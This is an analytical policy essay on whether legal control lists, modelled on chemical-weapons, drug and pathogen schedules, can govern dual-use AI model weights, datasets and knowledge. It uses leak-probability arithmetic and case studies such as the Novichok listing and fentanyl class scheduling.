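# Can lists of controlled items govern dual-use AI capabilities and knowledge?

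## How control lists work, and how information differs from material

A control list, or schedule, is a legal list of named items whose making, holding or transfer a government bans, licenses or requires people to declare. Governments use such lists to manage toxic chemicals, narcotic drugs, dangerous pathogens and the equipment that goes into weapons. Officials decide in advance which items are dangerous enough to list.

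Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether control lists could also cover hazards that consist of knowledge. An AI model that can help someone design a toxin or break into a computer network is a hazard, and a paper or dataset that teaches the same thing may be one too. But people can copy a file easily, and nobody can recall it once it is public. Whether a list can do much about such hazards depends on what a list needs in order to work, which is easiest to see with chemicals.

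### The parts of a list

An entry on a control list begins with a name that anyone can check. The *Handbook on Chemicals*, on the site of India's National Authority CWC, indexes each chemical by its schedule, its entry number and, where one exists, its Chemical Abstracts Service registry number, which is unique to that substance. Some entries name one exact structure. Others name a family of chemicals that share a molecular scaffold with parts that can vary, as explained by Costanzi Research, an online guide to the chemical lists. A family entry can cover many chemicals. The first schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention has just 16 entries by the count of Singapore Customs (2025), and the other two schedules are also short, yet the handbook covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023.

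Most entries include a quantity or technical parameter so that the duty applies only to dealings that matter. This is usually a weight for chemicals, and it is a performance figure for machines and electronics. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, says export lists cover goods only when they meet specific technical specifications.

The duty may be to obey a ban, obtain a licence or make a declaration, and it falls on the holder, a person or firm with an address that inspectors can visit. In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives the energy ministry, DESNZ, its powers over holders. Each year the country declares the plant sites that work with certain chemicals, and international inspectors may visit most of them.

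Finally, someone must be able to change the list. Four of the 16 entries in the convention's first schedule date only from June 2020. Export lists come mostly from informal groups of states that decide by consensus, SIPRI notes, so a single member can hold up a change. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia has been accused of doing this in one such group, the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI finds, however, that the groups still managed incremental updates.

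Four families of list matter here:

- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) into three schedules.
- Drug schedules name substances that people may not make, sell or possess without permission, and companion lists cover the ingredients; for some of these the British Home Office (2026) requires notice before export and tells exporters to allow at least 17 working days.
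- Pathogen lists name organisms and toxins, as entry 1C351 of the US export list does for "Human and Zoonotic Pathogens", in the extract that Vanderbilt University's *Controlled Chemicals* gives to its researchers.
- Export-control lists are the broadest family and run from chemicals and machine tools to software, with a licence as the usual duty.

The convention's three schedules are a useful model because their criteria are public. According to the *Annex on Chemicals* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, a chemical belongs in Schedule 1 if it has little or no peaceful use and either has served as a weapon or has high potential as one. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 is for those that industry may produce in bulk. So the drafters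 considered both how dangerous a chemical is and how much ordinary industry relies on it.

They also did not expect the list to cover every chemical weapon. The schedules identify chemicals for inspectors to monitor, and the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Under the convention's general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a weapon if someone intends it as one, whether or not it is on a schedule. Similarly, catch-all controls in export law let officials require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user.

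### One chemical from maker to buyer

Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 chemical. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, describes it as both a precursor of sulphur mustard and a widely used solvent in inks. Most buyers want it for making ink, so regulators have to allow nearly all of the trade while still detecting any purchase meant for weapons.

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to declare any plant site that produced, processed or consumed more than 1 tonne of such a precursor in any of the past three calendar years, or is expected to do so in the next. For the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2, the threshold is 1 kilogram. The declaration includes the plant's owner, address and capacity, and the tonnage that came in and went out. It also includes the purpose, such as whether the output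 went to another manufacturer, to a trader or abroad.

A site above 10 tonnes is subject to inspection. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and its inspectors may normally stay for up to 96 hours. They check the records to see whether any of the chemical is missing and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A site receives at most two of these routine inspections a year, on dates the OPCW chooses so that the owner cannot predict them.

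Storage and sale are the next points where the law can act. Inspectors consider how much a site typically stores when deciding how often to return. National rules can go further than the treaty. Singapore's licence guide, for example, lists storage and local sale as controlled activities, alongside production, processing, consumption, import and export.

Customs rules also cover thiodiglycol. It has its own customs code, 2930.70 in OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2022), and its own entry in the European Union's control list, 1C350.1. The Serbian Customs Administration (2020) lists that entry beside the chemical's registry number in a table for its officers. Exporters may send thiodiglycol only to countries that have joined the convention. For the treaty's first three years, they could also sell it to other countries with a certificate that named the end user and ruled out resale.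 Each state reports its imports and exports of every Schedule 2 chemical by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports.

The control has gaps. A site that handles half a tonne need not appear in any declaration, and mixtures with a low concentration are generally exempt, so tracking ends at about the point where the chemical is made into ink. The system's record is mixed, but this section is concerned with how it works. Every step relies on thiodiglycol being a physical substance. A tonne that leaves the reactor has to be stored, used or sold, and a seller who ships it no longer has it.

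### When the item is information

Much of what governments list is dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Export officials use the term more narrowly. The Swedish Government's *Government Communication on Strategic Export Controls* (2026) applies it to items, software and technologies made for civilian use that can also serve military purposes or the production of weapons of mass destruction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief on AI, notes that definitions vary between bodies and that US rules on pathogen research also include threats to public health, crops and the environment. The wider sense fits AI better, since a model may be misused by a criminal with no military backing.

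As the Swedish wording shows, control lists already cover some things that are not physical. The heading of the military list in the UK government (2025) control lists refers to "goods, software and technology", and SIPRI observes that many items on the Wassenaar and EU lists are intangible and can be sent electronically. To police them, a licensing authority needs skills such as digital forensics, which it may not have. If an engineer emails a controlled design abroad, the original stays on her computer, so a stock-take will not show a loss.

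The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem an "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines this as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He leaves aside false information, though it can also do harm. He distinguishes several forms of the hazard, three of which are relevant to control lists.

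A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a capable team, and a demonstration that something is possible can show them that the effort is worthwhile. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or piece of data that is already public. This saves an attacker the work of searching among countless ways to do harm for the best ones.

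The attention hazard makes it hard to list dangerous ideas, because a public list would itself reveal part of the hazard. A public list of chemicals gives a would-be poisoner a little guidance, though he still has to get hold of the chemical. Keeping the list of ideas secret would avoid revealing them, but then people could not know what they had to withhold. Bostrom adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

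Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms that information can cause, without making a case for or against censorship. He declines to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing. For cases that need action, he lists milder options than a ban, such as investing less in discovering certain information. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

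### Weights, and who holds them

Bostrom's examples do not include the file that holds an AI model's weights. The weights are an enormous set of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model gives useful answers, and they store what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model, and so of producing such a file, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

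An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on machines that its developer or a contractor controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting customers adjust a model for their own needs without receiving the weights. The OECD notes that openness comes in degrees, because a developer can open or restrict code, training data and weights separately.

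Control depends on who can still act after a model is released. The host of a model can update its filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with open release, which is irreversible. A hosted model therefore has a holder who can be inspected, much like the holder of a scheduled chemical. An open-weight model has such a holder only until release. After that, everyone who keeps a copy is a holder. Websites can still take down public copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find the file elsewhere.

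### Four things that "capability" can mean

People who propose to control AI capabilities may mean any of four things, and some of these would fit on a list much better than others.

**A published fact** might be a journal finding that makes some harmful task easier. A law can describe the finding, but there is no object to seize and no single holder to visit, because every reader has it.

A dataset, such as a collection of genetic sequences or laboratory results, is a file with an owner and a location. A list could name it, at least while few people have it. SIPRI notes that training data may count as "software" or "technology" under existing export rules.

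A set of model weights is also a file, and governments have already tried listing weights as controlled items. In January 2025 the US government placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), and in June 2026 it required a licence to transfer two named Anthropic model families, Mythos and Fable, to foreigners.

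A name identifies model weights less reliably than it identifies a chemical, though. Thiodiglycol has the same registry number everywhere, but anyone who trains a downloaded model a little further gets a new set of weights that may behave almost identically. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, already classes pre-trained weights, intermediate versions and fine-tuned versions as separate types in its *Glossary*. Bengio and colleagues describe research into marking weights and into determining whether one model descends from another, but making marks that survive modification remains an open problem. A list could therefore name the weights of a particular model, but it would have more trouble covering the models derived from it.

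People usually fear what a user can get a model to do, which is not an object. The *International AI Safety Report* defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions include the user's skill, the safeguards and the scaffolding, which is extra software that lets a model use tools such as a calculator. A host can reduce what users get from a model overnight by tightening a filter, without changing the weights. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model increases what users can get from it. Some abilities also appear unexpectedly during training, so even the developer may not know what to write in the list entry.

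A US executive order of 2023 tried to get around this by defining a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters) and partly by performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The definition included models that someone "could easily" modify to reach that performance, even if the developer had shipped them with safeguards. Officials can count parameters as they would count tonnes of solvent, but the performance criterion requires a prediction about what people will manage to do with the model, which officials can check only by testing.

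A control list could name datasets and weights because they are objects. It could at best describe a published fact, and regulators would have to measure the results a user gets with a model. The thiodiglycol controls were possible because the chemical could be both named and withheld. The case for lists in AI likewise depends on whether anyone can name the hazard in advance and then withhold it.

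Whether an item can be named on a list and whether access to it can be controlled are separate questions. For thiodiglycol, the answer to both is roughly yes. The smallpox genome is as easy to name as any chemical, but Bostrom wrote in 2011 that it was already in the public domain, so listing it now doesn't restrict access. If a hosted model turns out to have an unforeseen skill, the host can withdraw access within the hour, but nobody could have listed the skill beforehand.

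## The theoretical argument: what a hazard must be like for a list to control it

For a list to control a hazard, officials must be able to withhold it as well as name it in advance. They can withhold it only if it is scarce, inspectors can detect it, and police can seize it. It also helps if the hazard runs out with use, or at least stays in one place.

Export officials already apply a similar test. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), the group of states that agrees on export lists for arms and dual-use goods, has its members consider four criteria before they list a dual-use item. They ask whether countries outside the group can supply it, whether members can effectively control its export, whether they can write "a clear and objective specification" of it, and whether another regime already covers it. The first version of these criteria dates from 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control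 Lists* page still includes them beside the lists that members agreed in 2025. None of the four concerns danger, and military importance is a separate requirement, so a very dangerous item can still be a poor candidate for listing by the group's own standards.

The history of arms control supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from CNAS, a Washington think tank, finds that agreements are more feasible when the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, when states can comply in practice and check on each other, and when few states need to agree. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare failed partly because navies couldn't keep to them in wartime.

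### How information does on each condition

Information comes closest to meeting the naming condition, but even naming it is difficult. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that no clear line separates biological information that could only do harm from information that is safe to share. Even an account of how a common medicine works could help an attacker. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) takes a more hopeful view, proposing that experts break a broad hazard into smaller components of knowledge and control each one. It cites the chemical schedules as a precedent because they list precursors as well as finished weapons, but concedes that some harms may not divide so neatly.

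Precursor controls seem to be a weaker precedent than they look. A precursor is a substance, so a buyer must get it from someone who has it. Dividing a body of knowledge produces smaller pieces of knowledge, which may be easier to name but are no easier to keep from spreading.

Information is scarce only while few people have it, and using it doesn't reduce the supply. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) observes that weapons conventions apply to material goods. It adds that, according to research on information control, the forces that slow the spread of information keep weakening.

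*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates the ingredients of AI on how easily outsiders can detect them, keep others from using them and count them, and on how concentrated their supply is. Computing power, meaning the chips and machine time that training requires, rates high on all four. Algorithms rate low on detection and on keeping others out. A trained model rates low on detection and counting, medium on keeping others out, and high on concentration. These ratings are judgements, but the reasoning behind the model's low rating for detection is convincing. A single copy of a model needs relatively little computing power to run, so it is extremely hard to find every machine running one, and seizing one machine does not remove the copies on others.

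So information can pass some of these tests for a while, if it has few holders and they all keep it secret. How long this lasts can be partly calculated.

### One leak among a hundred holders

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 laboratories each hold one unit of a controlled material, and controls limit each laboratory's chance of leaking its unit to 1%. On average, one unit gets out. With 500 laboratories, about five units get out, which is still 1% of the total.

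Now suppose that the laboratories hold copies of the same hazardous file. The file stays contained only if none of them leaks. If each leaks with probability *p* and there are *N* of them, the chance of that is

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. With 500 laboratories it is under 1%. A leak becomes more likely than not at 69 holders. To have a 95% chance of containing the file among 100 holders, each one's chance of leaking would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

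Control that works well enough for the material would therefore probably fail for the file, even if it were enforced equally well. CNAS points out that few arms control agreements have had no violations, and that partly successful ones still reduce harm. In this simple model, however, a secret is either kept or lost, so control of it can't partly succeed.

The contrast is only roughly between matter and information. A pathogen sample is matter, but a thief with the right skills can grow more of it, so a single theft may be enough. Losing 1 unit in 100 is tolerable only if an attacker can't do much with one unit.

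### How long a secret lasts

Permanent containment is a lot to ask, and a list could be worth having if it merely delayed the spread. Keep the 100 holders and let each have a 1% chance of leaking per year. Together they produce about one leak a year, so the average wait for the first is

1 / (*N* × *p*) = 1 / (100 × 0.01) = 1 year.

The median wait is shorter, about eight months, because a few long waits pull up the average. With ten holders, the average wait would be ten years, and with 500 it would be about ten weeks. Halving the number of holders lengthens the average wait as much as making each holder twice as careful. This supports the view in *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) that as few people as possible should have access to techniques that could kill large numbers of people.

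Is 1% a reasonable figure? Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three real secrets that insiders exposed. He used a model of the same kind to ask how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed hidden. His cases and estimates were:

| Secret | People involved (upper estimate) | Years to exposure | Leak chance per person per year |
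|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance programme PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | about 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | about 4 in a million |
| Flawed forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | about 2.5 in 10,000 |

At the lowest rate, at most 2,531 people could share a secret for five years, and at most 125 for a century, if the chance of exposure was to stay at or below 5%.

These rates are for individuals, but each holder in the illustration is an institution. An institution reaches a 1% yearly chance when about 40 people know the secret at the highest of Grimes's rates, or about 2,400 at the lowest, so 1% is plausible for a laboratory or a company. But his rates are rough. He used high estimates of how many people were involved, which lowers the rate per person, and he studied only secrets that came out, which may raise it. His insiders also had wrongdoing to report, a motive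 that the staff of a well-run laboratory wouldn't have. He left out exposure by outsiders, and hackers are an obvious threat to anyone who holds model weights.

His formula also differs slightly from the one above. It treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the yearly rate of leaks, so the rate can never exceed one a year. The difference is negligible when leaks are rare, but for 100 holders at 1%, his version would give an average delay of about 1.6 years.

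### Relaxing the assumptions

These calculations assume that holders leak independently and that one leak is enough to spread the hazard.

Holders often share software, contractors and habits, so they tend to leak at the same time. For a given average risk, this improves the odds of containment. Suppose that half of each laboratory's 1% risk comes from a flaw that would expose all of them at once. The chance that nobody leaks rises from 37% to about 60% because leaks are concentrated in fewer events, but if the shared flaw is exploited, every laboratory leaks.

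Differences between holders, by contrast, lower the chance of containment. If 98 laboratories never leak and two leak half the time, the average risk is still 1%, but the chance of containment is only 25%. A licensing office would do better to find those two than to make every laboratory slightly more careful.

One leak may also not be enough, because the person who receives the file may be unable to use it or may tell nobody. If only one leak in ten reaches someone who will spread the file or misuse it, the average delay grows from one year to ten. The attacker may also need several pieces. Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous biology to a puzzle in which each piece is less dangerous the more of the others remain unknown. If the file is split into two parts, each useless alone, and half of the 100 laboratories hold one part and half hold the other, both parts escape only about 16% of the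 time, so the chance of containment rises to 84%. This is the best case for the decomposition that *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes, and it requires that different people hold the parts and that neither part is already public.

The number of holders usually grows, which makes an early leak more likely. If each of ten holders has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the median time to the first leak is about seven years. If the number of holders doubles every year, the median falls to about two and a half. Grimes's first published formula mishandled changes in the number of holders, so the chance of exposure appeared to fall as holders died. The *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time, so the cumulative chance of a leak can only rise.

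The other change is independent discovery. If an outside group would take four years on average to find the same thing, even perfect secrecy among the holders cannot make the average delay longer than four years. Leaks can also come from people who mean no harm. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warns that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release a hazard irretrievably.

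How fast AI capabilities really leak and spread is an empirical matter, and people have measured some of it.

### Coverage

All of this assumes that the hazard is on the list. A list's coverage is the share of hazardous items that it names. The total should include only items that somebody could make or obtain, since a poison that nobody knows how to design doesn't yet threaten anyone.

Design tools matter because they can reduce a list's coverage without anyone removing an entry. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people can make 200 hazardous chemicals and a list names 100 of them, so coverage is 50%. If software then proposes 1,800 more that work, coverage drops to 5%. Cheaper laboratory methods can have the same effect, and Lewis and colleagues note that information may become more hazardous over time when it depends on a technique that is about to get much cheaper.

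Officials can add entries, as they did with the Novichok nerve agents, but they first have to learn that an item exists, and software can propose candidates faster than a committee can list them. Officials can also list a whole family of chemical structures at once, which is called class-wide scheduling. This raises coverage quickly but also catches harmless members of the family, and it works only if the new hazards resemble the old ones.

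Rules for research have the same weakness. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, US policy on dual-use biology covered work only if it was one of seven kinds of experiment and used an organism from a subset of the federal list of dangerous agents. A scientist could tell whether the policy covered her project, which is an advantage. But as they say, it's easy to imagine hazardous work that meets only one condition or neither.

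A list with low coverage may still be useful, because the measure counts every item equally. If the 1,800 new chemicals are very hard to make, a poisoner will probably still use one of the listed 100. A better measure would weight each item by how likely someone is to use it, but those weights would be hard to estimate.

Catch-all controls cover some items that a list omits. In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that they should apply such controls to dual-use items that may have a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo. But these controls work only if officials can warn an exporter and stop a transfer, and they can't do either when anyone can download the file.

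### How a list can disclose the hazard

Adding entries to a public list also increases the attention hazard it creates. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the methods an attacker might try would work. An attacker choosing at random would need about 100 attempts on average. With a list of the methods that worry governments, he might need only one. Bostrom makes the general point that the more sharply defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

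An attacker who learns a chemical's name from a control list still has most of his work to do. If the hazard is a finding, however, an entry precise enough for a journal editor to recognise the finding may disclose most of it. A vague entry would disclose less, but the editor couldn't apply it. The "clear and objective specification" that makes a good export-control entry is therefore a drawback when the listed item is an idea.

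Bans and public warnings have sometimes drawn interest to a weapon. Lewis and colleagues recount that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that these powers thought the weapons useful, then developed and used them in the Second World War. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme. In both cases, a general signal of concern was enough, without a detailed list.

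Restricting a result late can be worse than not restricting it, because a public dispute over whether it should have been published draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Esvelt proposes keeping the list itself secret when companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. The companies would encrypt the orders and send them to be compared with a private database of hazardous sequences, and the experts who add entries wouldn't see one another's. A company could then refuse a dangerous order without reading the list. This seems workable because the customer needs a physical product and has to ask a supplier for it. A scientist can post a paper online without passing a check like this, so a secret list wouldn't stop her.

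### Where delay and obscurity help

Restricting information can still be worthwhile, because delay has value when defenders can use the time, even if the secret eventually gets out. With an average delay of one year and a constant risk of leaks, a secret has about a 92% chance of lasting through the month that a software company might need to write a fix, but about a 5% chance of lasting through a three-year vaccine programme.

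Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why software is the favourable case. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' machines may install it automatically. By contrast, they give HIV as an example of a virus that is very hard to vaccinate against. They also describe a weakness in buildings' master-key systems, which a researcher made public in 2003. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, so a year's notice would have helped landlords only if they were willing to replace their locks.

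To use the delay, defenders must also know what they are defending against, and each defender who learns the secret becomes another holder. Adding 50 defenders to the original 100 holders would cut the average delay from twelve months to eight. Telling defenders makes sense for a software flaw, but not if no defence is in prospect.

Bostrom considers a country that leads in military technology and accepts that its discoveries will leak, because it expects to stay a few steps ahead by making new ones. But leaks may become more frequent as the gap widens, Bostrom argues, and it may be impossible to keep a secret more than about one generation ahead of the enemy. If so, faster research would not lengthen the lead and would only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

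Another reply is that even partial obscurity deters the unskilled. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Lewis and colleagues conclude from similar reasoning that defenders may as well share easily discovered findings if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, since those attackers probably have them already. But when the attackers are many and unskilled, having to discover even an easy fact can be a hurdle worth leaving in place. The hurdle tends to get lower, though. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper published without code often prompts others to write tools that make it easy to apply.

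Few readers of hazardous information can use it, but how few depends on the hazard. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Where the obstacle is money, equipment or tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to write down), a leak does limited harm, and it makes more sense to list the scarce equipment than the information. An attacker who reads about the flaw in the bank's software may need almost no other preparation.

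## The record of lists for chemicals, drugs and pathogens

Chemicals, drugs and pathogens are physical things that people usually have to get from somebody who has them, so control lists should work better for them than for information. Even so, all three kinds of list have missed dangerous items, usually because somebody made or found a close relative of a listed item before officials had listed that relative. How much this matters depends partly on whether other legal provisions cover unlisted items.

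### The chemical schedules and the ban behind them

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban doesn't depend on its schedules, so it can cover chemicals they don't list. It rests on the general purpose criterion in Article II, which names no substances. According to the text on the OPCW's website, toxic chemicals and their precursors count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities" fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

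The words about types and quantities make the criterion easier to apply. Inspectors can compare the tonnage a factory owner stores with the tonnage his products need, even though they can't observe his intentions. If he holds far more than he could use, his claim to a peaceful purpose becomes hard to believe.

Chlorine, the standard example, is on none of the schedules and industry trades it freely, although armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. After the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria, people asked whether chlorine was really a chemical weapon. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* says it is one whenever someone releases it as a method of warfare, in terrorism or otherwise to hurt people or animals. The drafters also wanted to cover toxic chemicals that nobody had developed yet, which a list of names could not do.

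The ban also reaches much further than the list for toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The convention covers them because they are toxic chemicals, but according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, Schedule 1 names only two, one of which is ricin.

The criterion is harder to apply when a government claims that its purpose was lawful. Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre with a gas based on relatives of the painkiller fentanyl, and more than a hundred hostages died. The government did not say what the gas was. Bustamante-Elgueta, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs*, note that the convention has no category for "non-lethal" chemical weapons, and that these drugs don't qualify as riot control agents because they can kill at the doses forces would plausibly use. They regard this as a gap in the rules.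 Adding the drugs to a schedule would make them easier to monitor, but states would still have to agree on which uses by police are acceptable.

The schedules, then, have a narrower job than the ban, which is to tell states what to declare and inspectors where to go:

| Schedule | What it contains | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, and their closest precursors | Sarin, VX, ricin | A state may hold at most 1 tonne in total, and must declare any site that makes more than 100 grams a year |
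| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make on a large commercial scale | Thiodiglycol, the incapacitating agent BZ | Declaration above a threshold, routine inspection, trade only with member states |
| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in bulk | Cyanogen chloride | Declaration above a threshold, routine inspection |
| None | Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Declaration of certain production plants, which inspectors may also visit |

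Under the guidelines that the OPCW publishes for these schedules, states may consider a chemical for Schedule 1 if its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical and they can expect it to behave similarly, even if nobody has used it as a weapon. A chemical that has already served as a weapon may still be in Schedule 3, which carries the lightest duties, if industry needs it in large amounts.

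The last row of the table is perhaps the most interesting for AI, because the duty there depends on a plant's ability to make something dangerous. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's authority for the convention (NACWC), confirms that verification extends to facilities that make unscheduled organic chemicals. In its answers to questions from industry, NACWC explains that this is because someone could easily misuse such a plant to make chemical weapons.

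The convention's trade measures have "effectively contributed" to preventing proliferation, according to an account published by the WTO, which oversees world trade rules. That claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the weapons that states and terrorists would otherwise have built. The ban, the inspections and the trade rules were also introduced together, so it is difficult to say how much of any success is due to the schedules.

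### Novichok and the first amendment

The clearest test of how quickly the schedules can change began in 2018, when someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The Soviet Union had developed this family of agents under a secret programme in the 1980s. According to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* (Valenzuela-Tapia, Quintul and colleagues, 2025), the agents' designers meant to get round the controls of the time by exploiting the agents' novelty and how little outsiders knew about them.

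The agents were still not on the schedules at the time of the attack, more than twenty years after the convention took effect in 1997. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that this was the first amendment to the annex. The new entries applied from June 2020, about two years after the attack and more than thirty years after the agents were invented.

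The delay had a limited legal effect, because holding or using a Novichok agent as a weapon was already illegal in 2018 under the general purpose criterion. The amendment made the agents subject to the strict limits and declarations of Schedule 1, which give inspectors and licensing officers something definite to check. An earlier listing would probably not have prevented the poisoning, since whoever made the agent was very unlikely to declare it. It would have mattered more to a company or university that might have handled these chemicals without realising what they were.

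Listing whole families also let four entries cover many chemicals. According to India's National Authority CWC, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* includes 84 Schedule 1 chemicals that are new to the annex. A broad entry for chemicals of this kind causes little disruption, because so few people have a legitimate reason to make any member of the family.

Adding the agents to a public annex also meant disclosing something about them. One argument for disclosing as little as possible is that a published structure gives a skilled chemist a target to synthesise. But a company can't check its products against an entry that doesn't identify the chemicals, and doctors and detector makers need even more detail. The public has learned the agents' identities but not much else. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of an expert group that the organisation set up, says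 there is still a "paucity" of public information about the substances added in 2020. The group treats this as a problem for the OPCW itself, which needs to know how a chemical behaves to choose detectors and protective equipment.

One case is weak evidence, but the risk from the disclosure seems to have been tolerable, because someone who reads the entry is still far from having a nerve agent.

### Drugs, and listing a whole class

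Drug laws depend much more on the list itself. Schedules traditionally name substances one at a time, so a seller who slightly alters a molecule may have an unlisted product, known as a new psychoactive substance. Valenzuela-Tapia and colleagues describe these substances as designed to evade regulation while having effects similar to or stronger than those of illegal drugs. They cite a United Nations count of more than 1,200 reported over ten years. The chemical schedules, by comparison, have been amended once since 1997.

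The difference in pace comes largely from money. Someone who makes a new nerve agent has few customers, but someone who makes a new drug that isn't on the schedule can sell it openly until officials add it, and can then switch to another unlisted drug.

Fentanyl shows how large the task of listing drugs can become. It is a valuable medicine for severe pain and a leading cause of fatal overdoses. Chemists have produced more than 1,400 derivatives of it, according to Bustamante-Elgueta and colleagues, and some countries' lists omit the newer ones. Officials could in theory add all of them by name, but any new derivative would still be legal until it was listed too.

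Since 2018 the United States has scheduled fentanyl-related substances as a class, so a substance that fits the class description is illegal even if nobody has made it before. Officials usually list a drug after it has appeared on the street and a laboratory has identified it.

Bustamante-Elgueta and colleagues report, citing a single earlier paper, that the approach has had "some success" in curbing the appearance of new fentanyl analogues. The evidence would not support a much stronger claim. Curbing new analogues is also a narrower achievement than reducing deaths. In 2023, five years after the change, the United States had more than 80,000 opioid-related deaths, most of which involved fentanyl or a closely related drug.

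Those deaths suggest that closing a gap in a list has a limited effect when the main product is already on the list and people sell it anyway. When community programmes in Washington, D.C., sent used syringes for analysis, about 72% contained fentanyl and about 11% contained the most common analogue. The deaths don't show that class-wide scheduling failed, because it targeted new substances and fentanyl was already a controlled drug. Deaths might have been higher if sellers had kept introducing new versions.

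National borders limit the method too. According to the review, measures China adopted on its own have done little to counter rapid illicit innovation, so experts want class-wide controls with stronger international backing.

The main objection to listing a class is that it hinders research. Some relatives of fentanyl are medicines for people or animals, and others might become medicines or antidotes. Small changes to the molecule can affect pain relief and suppressed breathing, the usual cause of death in an overdose, to different degrees, so structure is only a rough guide to harm. A scientist looking for a safer painkiller may need permission to handle a compound before anyone knows whether it is dangerous, useful or inert. Bustamante-Elgueta and colleagues, who want drug research to put safety ahead of potency, favour scheduling by class as long as it preserves legitimate research.

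New psychoactive substances include relatives of fentanyl, LSD and PCP, and a rule that controls one of these classes has no effect on the others. Sellers who can't find an unlisted member of one class can look for another class with similar effects, and legislators then have to write a new rule. They will probably have to do so less often than if they listed substances one by one, which is an improvement, but they are still responding to what sellers do.

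### Pathogens, and the trouble with species names

Pathogen lists are usually taxonomic, naming organisms by species or by a wider group. This assumes that an organism's classification indicates what it can do. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* that this assumption often fails, making the lists too narrow in some places and too broad in others.

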